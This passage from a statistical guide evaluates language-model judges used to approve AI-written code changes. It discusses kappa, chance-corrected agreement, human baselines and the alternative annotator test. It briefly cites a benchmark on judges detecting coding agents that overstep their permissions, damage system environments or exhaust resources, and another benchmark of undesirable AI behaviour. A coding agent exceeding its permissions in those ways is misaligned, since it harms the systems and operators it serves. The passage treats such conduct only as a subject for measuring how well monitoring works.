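But an approval predictor's job is to decide individual cases, and the two kinds of error may not deserve equal weight there. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges examined 1,000 outputs, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 and wrongly flagged 133 good outputs, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. In the code pipeline, choosing Judge A would stop 16 more bad changes but send 64 more good ones to engineers, about 21 hours of work at twenty minutes each. That extra work is worthwhile if the bad changes leak customer data, but not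 if they misspell comments. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at the separate error rates too.

The table below collects the results for the two predictors.

| Measure | Predictor A (approves everything) | Predictor B (catches 15 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Agreement on acceptances | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Agreement on rejections | 0% | 46.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.45 |
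| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.86 |

### Why kappa falls when one verdict is rare

Predictor B misses 25% of bad changes and wrongly rejects about 3% of good ones. With those rates fixed, raw agreement is 86% and kappa is 0.72 if half the changes are bad. If 2% are bad, raw agreement rises to 96.5% and kappa falls to 0.45. If 0.2% are bad, raw agreement is 96.9% and kappa is only 0.08. Balanced accuracy is 0.86 in all three cases.

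Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. When one verdict dominates, chance agreement is close to 100%, so raw agreement can exceed it only slightly, and a few disagreements can eliminate that margin.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a veterinary example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, keeping the number of agreements at 53, and kappa rose to 0.77.

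The 0.18 reflects real disagreement about which dogs to bar from breeding. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner would have barred, both would have barred only one, and agreement on "no" was 22%. This matters to anyone who relies on these examinations to keep affected dogs out of a breeding programme.

When kappa is low, researchers often turn to PABAK. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate the reasoning steps of AI agents and asked three experts to check its annotations in 25 logs. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. The researchers consider PABAK more informative because nearly all the annotations were correct.

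PABAK supports the claim that disagreements were rare, but it does not show that the experts could agree on which annotations were wrong. Two of them gave the same verdict on 98.8% of 415 annotations of single steps, yet their kappa was −0.006. Those figures imply that they disagreed on five annotations and never both marked the same one as wrong. This may be bad luck, given how few errors there were to find, but the data provide no evidence that these two experts recognise the same errors.

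*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested how well language-model judges detect coding agents overstepping their permissions. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the system environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to how rare those violations were. Rare violations do make kappa unstable, but a judge that missed all of them would also score about zero. If annotators flag 5 runs in 1,000 and the judge flags 5 different ones, raw agreement is 99% and kappa is −0.005, even though the judge found none of the violations the annotators flagged. Only the counts in all four cells of the two-by-two table can distinguish that judge from one that caught most violations and raised a few false alarms.

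Kappa and raw agreement also shift if a company includes extra suspected bad changes in its sample, so the company has to weight the items before using either figure to describe everyday work.

### The 21-judge study

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for language-model judges. It covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. It also measures how consistent the judges were and whether an answer's position or length affected their judgments.

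All three benchmarks ask a judge to compare two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, which humans labeled "A", "B" or "tie". JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, 21 judges | Kappa, 21 judges | Average gap |
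|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.511, while its raw agreement was 0.849. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that chance agreement is about one third because MT-Bench has three balanced labels, and that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

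The arithmetic does not support this. With chance agreement of one third, raw agreement of 0.85 gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775.

If the human labels are equally common, chance agreement is one third however the judge's verdicts are distributed. Chance correction alone would lower 0.849 to 0.511 only if chance agreement were 69%, which would require one label to be much more common than the others. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. The RewardBench results match the formula. With two equally common labels, kappa should be twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.880 for GPT-5.4, and the reported value is 0.879.

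Ties are a better explanation for MT-Bench. When computing raw agreement, Norman and colleagues leave out every comparison that the humans called a tie. They mention no such exclusion for kappa, and they describe the benchmark as having three labels when they discuss kappa. If kappa includes the ties, the two figures are computed from different sets of comparisons.

Including or excluding ties can change both raw agreement and kappa, as an invented example shows. Suppose humans label 1,000 comparisons as 400 "A", 400 "B" and 200 "tie". A judge never outputs "tie", splits its verdicts evenly between A and B, and matches the humans on 85% of the 800 comparisons that have a winner. Over those 800, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. Over all 1,000, the judge gets every tie wrong, so raw agreement drops to 68%. Chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47. If a report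 compares the raw agreement of 0.85 without ties to the kappa of 0.47 with ties, the gap is 38 points, of which the chance correction accounts for 15 and the ties for 23.

Real judges tend to avoid ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties, even though it was allowed to. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported the benchmark's original results, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what the newer study found for its better judges.

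This is strong circumstantial evidence that kappa includes the ties, though only the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, could settle it. Their advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, provided both figures cover the same items. In the code pipeline, "cannot tell" answers could cause the same confusion if an evaluator dropped them from one calculation but not the other.

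The study also found that a judge's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because neighbouring MT-Bench scores differ by only about 0.6 points on average, so tiny differences change the order. The benchmarks also measure different things, since a judge can agree with people's preferences without being able to spot an incorrect proof.

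### Agreement in healthcare

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of language-model judges. In the 13 studies they examined for raw agreement between the judges and experts, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In the 10 they examined for kappa, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of correcting for chance.

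Even the raw figures are hard to compare, because the tasks differ in the number of possible verdicts. The lowest, 0.66, came from a task in which the judge chose among four labels for the relation between biomedical terms. The PABAK formula converts 0.66 to 0.55 with four labels, but would convert it to 0.32 with two.

One study in the review reported raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Li and colleagues present this as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. The figures imply chance agreement of about 51%. An even split between two ratings would produce about the same figure, so 51% would suggest a dominant rating only if there were more than two. With five possible ratings, for example, an even split would give 20%. To interpret the gap, readers need to know the number of categories and how often the raters used each.

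The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Another study in the review reported that its judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching any one of several people is much easier than matching most of them, so "83% agreement with experts" is ambiguous unless the report specifies which was measured.

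### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words. On the most common scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect" (*Whose Safety?*, 2026). The boundaries between these labels are conventions. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and note that their kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on one scale and "poor" on two others.

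Minimum standards vary too. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between judge and humans. With two possible verdicts, that corresponds to raw agreement of at least 85%. A predictor that approved everything would meet this threshold if reviewers rejected at most 15% of outputs.

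Even if everyone used the same scale to label kappa values, a predictor's label could still change, because kappa depends on the base rate. Predictor B's agreement is "moderate" when 2% of changes are bad and "substantial" when half are, although its error rates are the same in both cases. A company does better to set limits on the miss rate and the false rejection rate, based on the harm each error does, before it sees the results.

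### Confidence intervals when items are related

A kappa of 0.45 from 1,000 changes is imprecise because it depends heavily on the 20 that reviewers rejected. If the changes are independent, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.60.

Code changes are often related, so an interval that treats them as independent can be too narrow. For example, an agent may produce ten changes for one task, all built on the same misunderstanding. If the predictor overlooks the problem in one change, it will probably overlook it in all ten. Kowalska and colleagues describe the same lack of independence between the two eyes of one dog.

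A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. If each group contains m items and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 changes come from 100 tasks with ten changes each, and the correlation is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the sample gives about as much precision as 357 independent changes. The margin of error around Predictor B's 96.5% raw agreement grows from 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

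For kappa and the other coefficients, a bootstrap is easier. It estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times. The analyst draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the sample, putting each back before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst includes all of a task's changes each time it is drawn, computes kappa on the result, repeats the process 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. This range also stays within kappa's limits, whereas the usual approximation can go beyond them. For the dogs' right eyes, Kowalska and colleagues got an upper limit of 1.17 from the approximation, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

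When items come in groups, the bootstrap must resample whole groups rather than individual items. *AVCORP* reports a kappa of 0.96 between its judge and the choices its annotators agreed on, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.00 from 2,000 resamples of individual items. But the 100 rounds in the sample came from 25 games, and if rounds from the same game resemble one another, the true interval is wider. Even resampling by game would give only a rough interval with so few games or with very few disagreements, and with no disagreements it would wrongly suggest complete certainty.

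MT-Bench has the same structure, since its comparisons all concern answers to 80 questions, with about 30 comparisons per question. If the correlation within questions were 0.1, the 2,391 comparisons would carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Norman and colleagues give no intervals for agreement because they treat each benchmark as the whole population of interest. That is defensible for describing the benchmark, but a company choosing a judge cares about new questions, and a half-point difference between two judges is very weak evidence of which will do better on those.

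If engineers sampled changes unevenly, such as by reviewing every change the predictor refused but only a tenth of those it accepted, the analyst should resample each group separately and keep the weights. *Whose Safety?* resamples within strata in this way. To compare two predictors, the analyst should score both on the same resampled changes and record the difference each time. The predictors often make errors on the same difficult changes, so the interval for the difference can be much narrower than one would expect from their separate intervals.

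## Comparing the predictor with a human reviewer

An 85% agreement rate between a predictor and an engineer is poor if two engineers agree on 98% of changes, but about as good as anyone can expect if they agree on 80%. To interpret the figure, a company needs to know the rate of human–human agreement, which is how often two reviewers working independently give the same verdict on the same changes. It can then check whether the predictor agrees with a reviewer as often as another reviewer would.

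### The limit set by reviewers' mistakes

Suppose every change has one correct verdict and each reviewer gives it with probability h. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens with probability

h² + (1 − h)².

A predictor that is right with probability m agrees with a reviewer with probability

mh + (1 − m)(1 − h).

With h = 0.9, two reviewers agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of changes. A perfect predictor agrees with a reviewer on only 90%, because the reviewer is wrong on the other 10%. An evaluator who scored the predictor against that reviewer would count each of the reviewer's mistakes as a predictor error.

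Subtracting the reviewers' agreement with each other from the predictor's agreement with a reviewer leaves

(m − h)(2h − 1).

If h is above one half, 2h − 1 is positive, so the predictor agrees with reviewers more often than reviewers agree with each other exactly when m is greater than h. With h = 0.9, a predictor that is right 95% of the time agrees with a reviewer on 86% of changes, and one that is right 85% of the time agrees on 78%.

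The calculation also works in reverse. If two reviewers agree on a share a of changes, and the predictor agrees with a reviewer on a share b, then

h = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

m = (b − 1 + h) / (2h − 1).

Agreement of 82% and 86% gives h = 0.9 and m = 0.95. The company would then know how often its predictor is right without knowing the correct verdict on any change. This method usually doesn't work, because reviewers and predictors tend to make mistakes on the same changes.

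### Shared mistakes

In the extreme case, the same changes fool every reviewer and the predictor. They then agree on everything, however often they are wrong.

When a predictor and human reviewers share some mistakes, a less accurate predictor can agree with reviewers more often. Suppose 10% of changes contain a hidden fault that each reviewer catches 30% of the time and the predictor never catches. On the other 90%, the reviewers and the predictor are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. A reviewer is then right on 88.5% of changes and the predictor on 85.5%. Yet the predictor agrees with a reviewer on about 88% of changes, while two reviewers agree on about 87%. This happens because the reviewer's accuracy h is only 0.3 on the faulty changes, so 2h − 1 is negative and lower predictor accuracy raises agreement there.

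In practice, models and people seem to find the same answers hard to judge. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, language-model judges marked answers and had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with two human graders, close to the graders' kappa with each other. But where two judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, the human graders disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as where the judges agreed. The two judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, though this overlap is between models and doesn't show that people make the same errors.

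*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version of the reverse calculation that lets reviewers have different error rates on good and bad items. It requires known human error rates and still assumes that the judge's mistakes and the human's are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Agreement figures cannot confirm that assumption. The company needs some verdicts it trusts more than an ordinary reviewer's, such as an expert's after a long investigation.

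### Early comparisons

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, reported that the labellers who supplied its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group of labellers agreed about 77% of the time. If labellers made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller chose the preference most labellers would share about 84% of the time. Even a reward model that always predicted that preference would then have matched one labeller on only about 84% of comparisons.

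In the original MT-Bench paper of 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Under the same assumptions, the experts would be right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%. However, anything that sways both the model and the experts, such as a confident tone, would raise their agreement without making GPT-4 a better judge.

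### Comparing like with like

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that researchers tend to compare a model judge with a pooled human label, such as an average or majority, but compare each human with other individuals. Pooling removes some of the noise in individual labels, so the judge has an easier target to match.

The formulas above show how comparing a predictor with a majority vote can make it look better than it is. If three reviewers are each right on 90% of changes and make mistakes independently, their majority is right on 97.2%. A predictor that is right on only 85% agrees with that majority on 83% of changes, while two reviewers agree with each other on 82%. The predictor therefore seems slightly better than a human, although it makes 1.5 times as many mistakes. It agrees with an individual reviewer on only 78% of changes. For this reason, *When Agreement Hides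 Disagreement* also treats the judge as one more rater and compares its average agreement across all judge–human pairs with the average across all human–human pairs.

Both averages should also cover the same items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users contradict them. Their language-model judge agreed with an expert on 82.2% of labels across 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of those responses, and the two experts agreed on 77.5% of labels. These averages cover different sets of responses, so the judge's higher figure may not mean that it matched the first expert better than the second expert did.

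One label, which records whether the chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim, shows why the comparison is unsafe. The judge agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of the 320 responses, and the experts agreed with each other on 69 of the 100 that both labelled. But the judge matched the experts on only 31 of those 69 responses (44.9%). Even if it had matched the first expert on all of the other 31 responses, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, fewer than the second expert did. The judge was much better at telling whether the chatbot kept its claim at all, so most of its disagreements with the experts were about the finer distinctions.

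### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people judge the same items independently, and so does the model. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Leave one reviewer out. For each item, find the share of the remaining reviewers who gave the same verdict as the model, and the share who gave the same verdict as the reviewer left out.
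2. Credit the model with the item if its share is at least as high as the reviewer's, and credit the reviewer if theirs is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both. The proportions of items credited to each are their advantage probabilities.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's advantage probability exceeds the reviewer's minus a margin, ε. The margin favours the model because it is cheaper than a person.
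4. Repeat this for every reviewer and correct for multiple tests, since each additional test is another chance of a lucky result. With three reviewers and a 5% false discovery rate, the limits for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and counts it and every smaller one as a win for the model.
5. Divide the wins by the number of reviewers. The model passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

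When three reviewers can only accept or refuse, the reviewer left out does better than the model only if all three reviewers agree and the model disagrees with them. The model does better only if it agrees with the other two reviewers and the reviewer left out disagrees with them. Every other case is a tie.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each review the same 100 changes. The predictor matches all three reviewers on 63 changes and none of them on 15. It matches everyone but Ana on 10, everyone but Ben on 5, and everyone but Carla on 1. On the remaining 6, it matches only one reviewer.

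| Reviewer left out | Predictor's advantage probability | Reviewer's advantage probability | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0017 | 0.024 |
| Ben | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| Carla | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.057 | 0.40 |

With ε = 0.2, the predictor beats Ana and Ben but not Carla, so its winning rate is two-thirds and it passes. With ε = 0.15, it beats none of them. Without the correction, Ana's p-value of 0.024 would have counted as a win, but the predictor would still have failed with only one win in three.

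This predictor passed even though its advantage probability was lower than every reviewer's. With ε = 0.2, a win means only that the predictor is probably less than 20 percentage points behind the reviewer.

### Choosing the margin

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model gets more leeway against experts because they cost more and are harder to match. That makes sense for labelling research data, but less so in a code pipeline, where the company probably has its best engineers review the changes that can do the most harm.

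The choice of the margin ε can decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A critic can fairly object that evaluators can pick a margin that gives them the pass they want.

But any test of whether a model is "not much worse" has to define "much", and an informal comparison of two percentages leaves each reader to define it. The better answer to the objection is to fix ε before seeing the results, give a reason for the choice and report the results at stricter values too. A company that could tolerate at most five extra disagreements per hundred changes should not adopt the ε of 0.2 used in a test on summaries of news articles.

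### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed when the prompt contained no worked examples. Two of the models could not process images, so the results for the last two tasks cover only four.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
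| LGBTeen: assess emotional support in replies | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: choose the better conversation | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: answer questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: rate prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
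| CEBaB-S: give star ratings from reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: describe features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

At least one model passed on eight datasets, and on a ninth, SummEval, when the prompt included four worked examples. But only 25 of the 56 model-dataset pairs passed without examples. Finding that some model can replace annotators on each of most tasks is much weaker than finding that one particular model can replace them on most tasks.

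MT-Bench is the only dataset on which no model passed, although GPT-4 had seemed to outdo the experts on it in 2023. In the subset that Calderon and colleagues used, which included ties, experts agreed with one another on 66% of items and GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68%. GPT-4o's winning rate was zero, even though an informal comparison of these percentages would favour it. Each expert judged only about 82 of these items, so the failure may reflect a shortage of data.

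Results also varied within a dataset. On skin lesions, every model passed the test for features that involve colour but did poorly on shape. A company should expect a predictor to pass for some kinds of change and fail for others, so it should test each kind separately and correct for the extra tests.

Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough with ε = 0.2, and that ε = 0.1 typically takes 100 to 150. Each reviewer also has to judge a fair number of these items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied the test to a study in which 288 people rated only 10 pairs each, so no individual comparison had enough data for the winning rate to be informative. The paper instead used the model's average advantage probability, which pools the comparisons but does not give a yes-or-no answer.

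### Why a small difference does not show equivalence

Many studies skip the formal test and report that the judge agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, had six people label 90 responses, two per response. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the kappa between human labellers was within 0.05 of that. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

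The judge may match a human reviewer, but 90 items are too few to establish that. At this level of agreement, the 95% margin of error on the human–human kappa alone is about ±0.15, so the judge could be clearly worse or clearly better than a person. Smaller samples also make it easier to find no significant difference, so treating that result as evidence of a match would reward the company for collecting less data.

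Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model differs from people by more than a set margin, and the data have to rule that out. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) bases one on Krippendorff's alpha. It computes alpha for a group of people, replaces one person's labels with the model's, and computes alpha again, repeating this for each person. Two one-sided tests then check whether the model neither lowers nor raises alpha by more than the margin, which is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

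He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site.

| | Film ratings | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the model's two p-values | 0.004 (pass) | 0.155 (fail) |

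The model failed on PolitiFact even though it hardly changed alpha. He et al. attribute this to small margins and greater variability. The margin was unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten runs, so in some runs the model must have had almost no room to pass.

Passing the test would also have meant little, because one person's labels barely affect alpha in a group of 43. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin, so a random labeller could have passed with enough data. The t-test also treats each of 300 bootstrap resamples as a new observation, so a researcher can shrink the p-values by resampling more often, without collecting new labels.

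An equivalence test can also fail a predictor for being better than people. If a predictor makes fewer mistakes than the engineer it replaces, agreement in the group rises and may exceed the test's upper limit. This is appropriate for researchers who want a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion. A company that wants good verdicts needs only a non-inferiority test, such as the alternative annotator test, which checks that the predictor is not worse than people by more than the margin.

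### A test for changing groups of reviewers

Both tests replace all of one person's labels, so they suit a fixed group in which everyone judges the same items. A company that assigns three of ten engineers to each change does not have such a group. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. All three researchers behind the alternative annotator test worked on it.

The procedure resamples the items many times. For each item, it draws three human verdicts and replaces one with the model's. It then compares alpha across the resample with and without the replacements. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the resamples. By default, the margin for three reviewers is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If human alpha is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the model included must stay above about 0.56.

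Because real datasets seldom include the correct answers, Omar and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated datasets. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. One real dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels. On that dataset, the procedure passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

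The study then covered 18 current and recent models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed (35%), and 95 passed (47%) with each model's best prompt. In 49 of the 71, alpha was higher with the model than without it, so an equivalence test might have rejected some of the most useful judges.

All these tests replace one reviewer in a group with the predictor, but in the pipeline the predictor decides most changes alone. A mistake that two other engineers would have outvoted then goes straight into the codebase. Passing the tests therefore supports giving the predictor one vote among several more directly than it supports letting the predictor merge changes by itself.

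### Careless reviewers and weak baselines

A predictor can pass this comparison because the reviewers are often wrong. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree with each other on 58% of changes. A predictor that is right 75% of the time agrees with a reviewer on 60% and beats the human baseline, although it is wrong on a quarter of changes.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models give in when users attack their knowledge, reports a human–human baseline kappa of 0.395 on 30 shared items. The judge's kappa with the humans was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes the low agreement more to ambiguous cases near the boundary between labels than to the judge. That is plausible, but human agreement this low is an easy standard for a judge to meet. With only 30 items, the human–human kappa could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

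When human reviewers agree closely with one another, a predictor's poor agreement with them can't be attributed to noise in the human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Two small, older judge models correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the people's average, even though the models nearly always gave exactly the same scores when asked again.

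Trying many predictors also makes it easier to get a pass. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade German students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the alternative annotator test on 90 of 103 grading criteria. But they tried about 50 combinations on most tasks and more on one, and only 42% of the individual results were passes. The best result of 50 is probably partly due to luck, so a company should choose its predictor on one sample and test it on another. Baumartz and colleagues also found that on tasks where the human graders agreed less, it was easier to replace a grader without lowering agreement.

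The usual safeguard is to report human–human agreement beside the result and require a minimum. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because random verdicts can fall within their margin when agreement is very low. If one of three reviewers gives random verdicts, only one of the three pairs still agrees beyond chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. That loss is within the margin when human alpha is below about 0.13. In their simulations, random models never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. Calderon and colleagues also advise a smaller ε and more items when human reviewers agree poorly.

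Still, 0.2 only keeps out nonsense. Code reviewers with an alpha of 0.2 would be a poor standard for changes that handle payments.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the company has asked the right people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low correlation. They seem to have been rating something else, and the experts predicted their ratings no better than the judge did. A correction for noisy raters cannot detect this, because both panels appear reliable.

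Comparing the predictor with careless reviewers can still be useful, depending on what the company wants to know. If tired engineers currently approve changes after a quick glance, a predictor that matches them may leave the codebase no worse off. But matching them does not show that the predictor would meet the standard of a careful panel. A company that wants to measure the predictor against both standards can run the test twice, once with ordinary reviews and once with reviewers who have time to investigate.

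### Rare, serious mistakes

The alternative annotator test gives every item the same weight, so a predictor can pass while missing every bad change. Suppose three reviewers agree on all of 100 changes, accepting 95 and refusing 5. A predictor that accepts everything ties with each reviewer on 95 changes and loses on 5. Its advantage probability is 0.95, compared with 1 for each reviewer, and the p-value for each comparison is about 0.012 even with the strictest suggested margin, ε = 0.1. All three results remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons, so the predictor passes with a winning rate of 1.

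Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and found something close to it in SummEval. Experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Mistral's model also gave mostly top scores. Its advantage probability on that question was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models, although its scores across the dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'.

They propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the example, the 5 refused changes together then count as much as the 95 accepted ones, the predictor's advantage probability falls to 0.5, and the predictor fails. The weighting also leaves the 100 changes with only about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, so the usual advice of 50 to 100 items is far too few for a pipeline in which bad changes are rare.

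An average can hide poor agreement with one group of reviewers or on one group of changes. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of conversations rated for safety by people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education. Four models passed when the raters came from the whole pool, but only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. In a company, an average might similarly hide the objections of a minority such as security engineers.

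Weighting by label still gives a misspelled comment and a leaked password the same weight if reviewers would refuse both. The company can test the most harmful kinds of change separately with a stricter margin, or read every change that all the reviewers refused and the predictor accepted. The example has only five such changes, which an engineer could read in under two hours.

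## Testing for position, length and self-preference biases

A predictor can agree with reviewers most of the time and still favour one kind of output. Suppose two coding agents, X and Y, each write a fix for 1,000 bugs, and reviewers prefer X's fix for 500 bugs and Y's for the other 500. One predictor disagrees with the reviewers on 100 bugs, 50 in each direction. A second predictor also disagrees on 100, but always in favour of X, because X writes longer explanations. Both predictors have a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.8, but the first rates the agents equal, while the second has X winning 60% to 40%.

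An evaluator can test for such a bias by changing one feature of an output while keeping its quality the same, then checking whether the verdict changes. This doesn't require reference verdicts, but someone has to confirm that the quality is the same.

### Position

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears. To test for this, the evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and computes two numbers. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice when the order changes. The lean is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer.

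Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of fixes in both orders. It picks the same fix both times on 80 pairs, whichever came first on 15, and whichever came second on 5. The flip rate is 20%. The fix shown first wins 80 + 30 = 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%, so the lean is 0.05. If the 20 flips had split evenly, the lean would be zero, but the judge's choice would still depend on the order for a fifth of the pairs.

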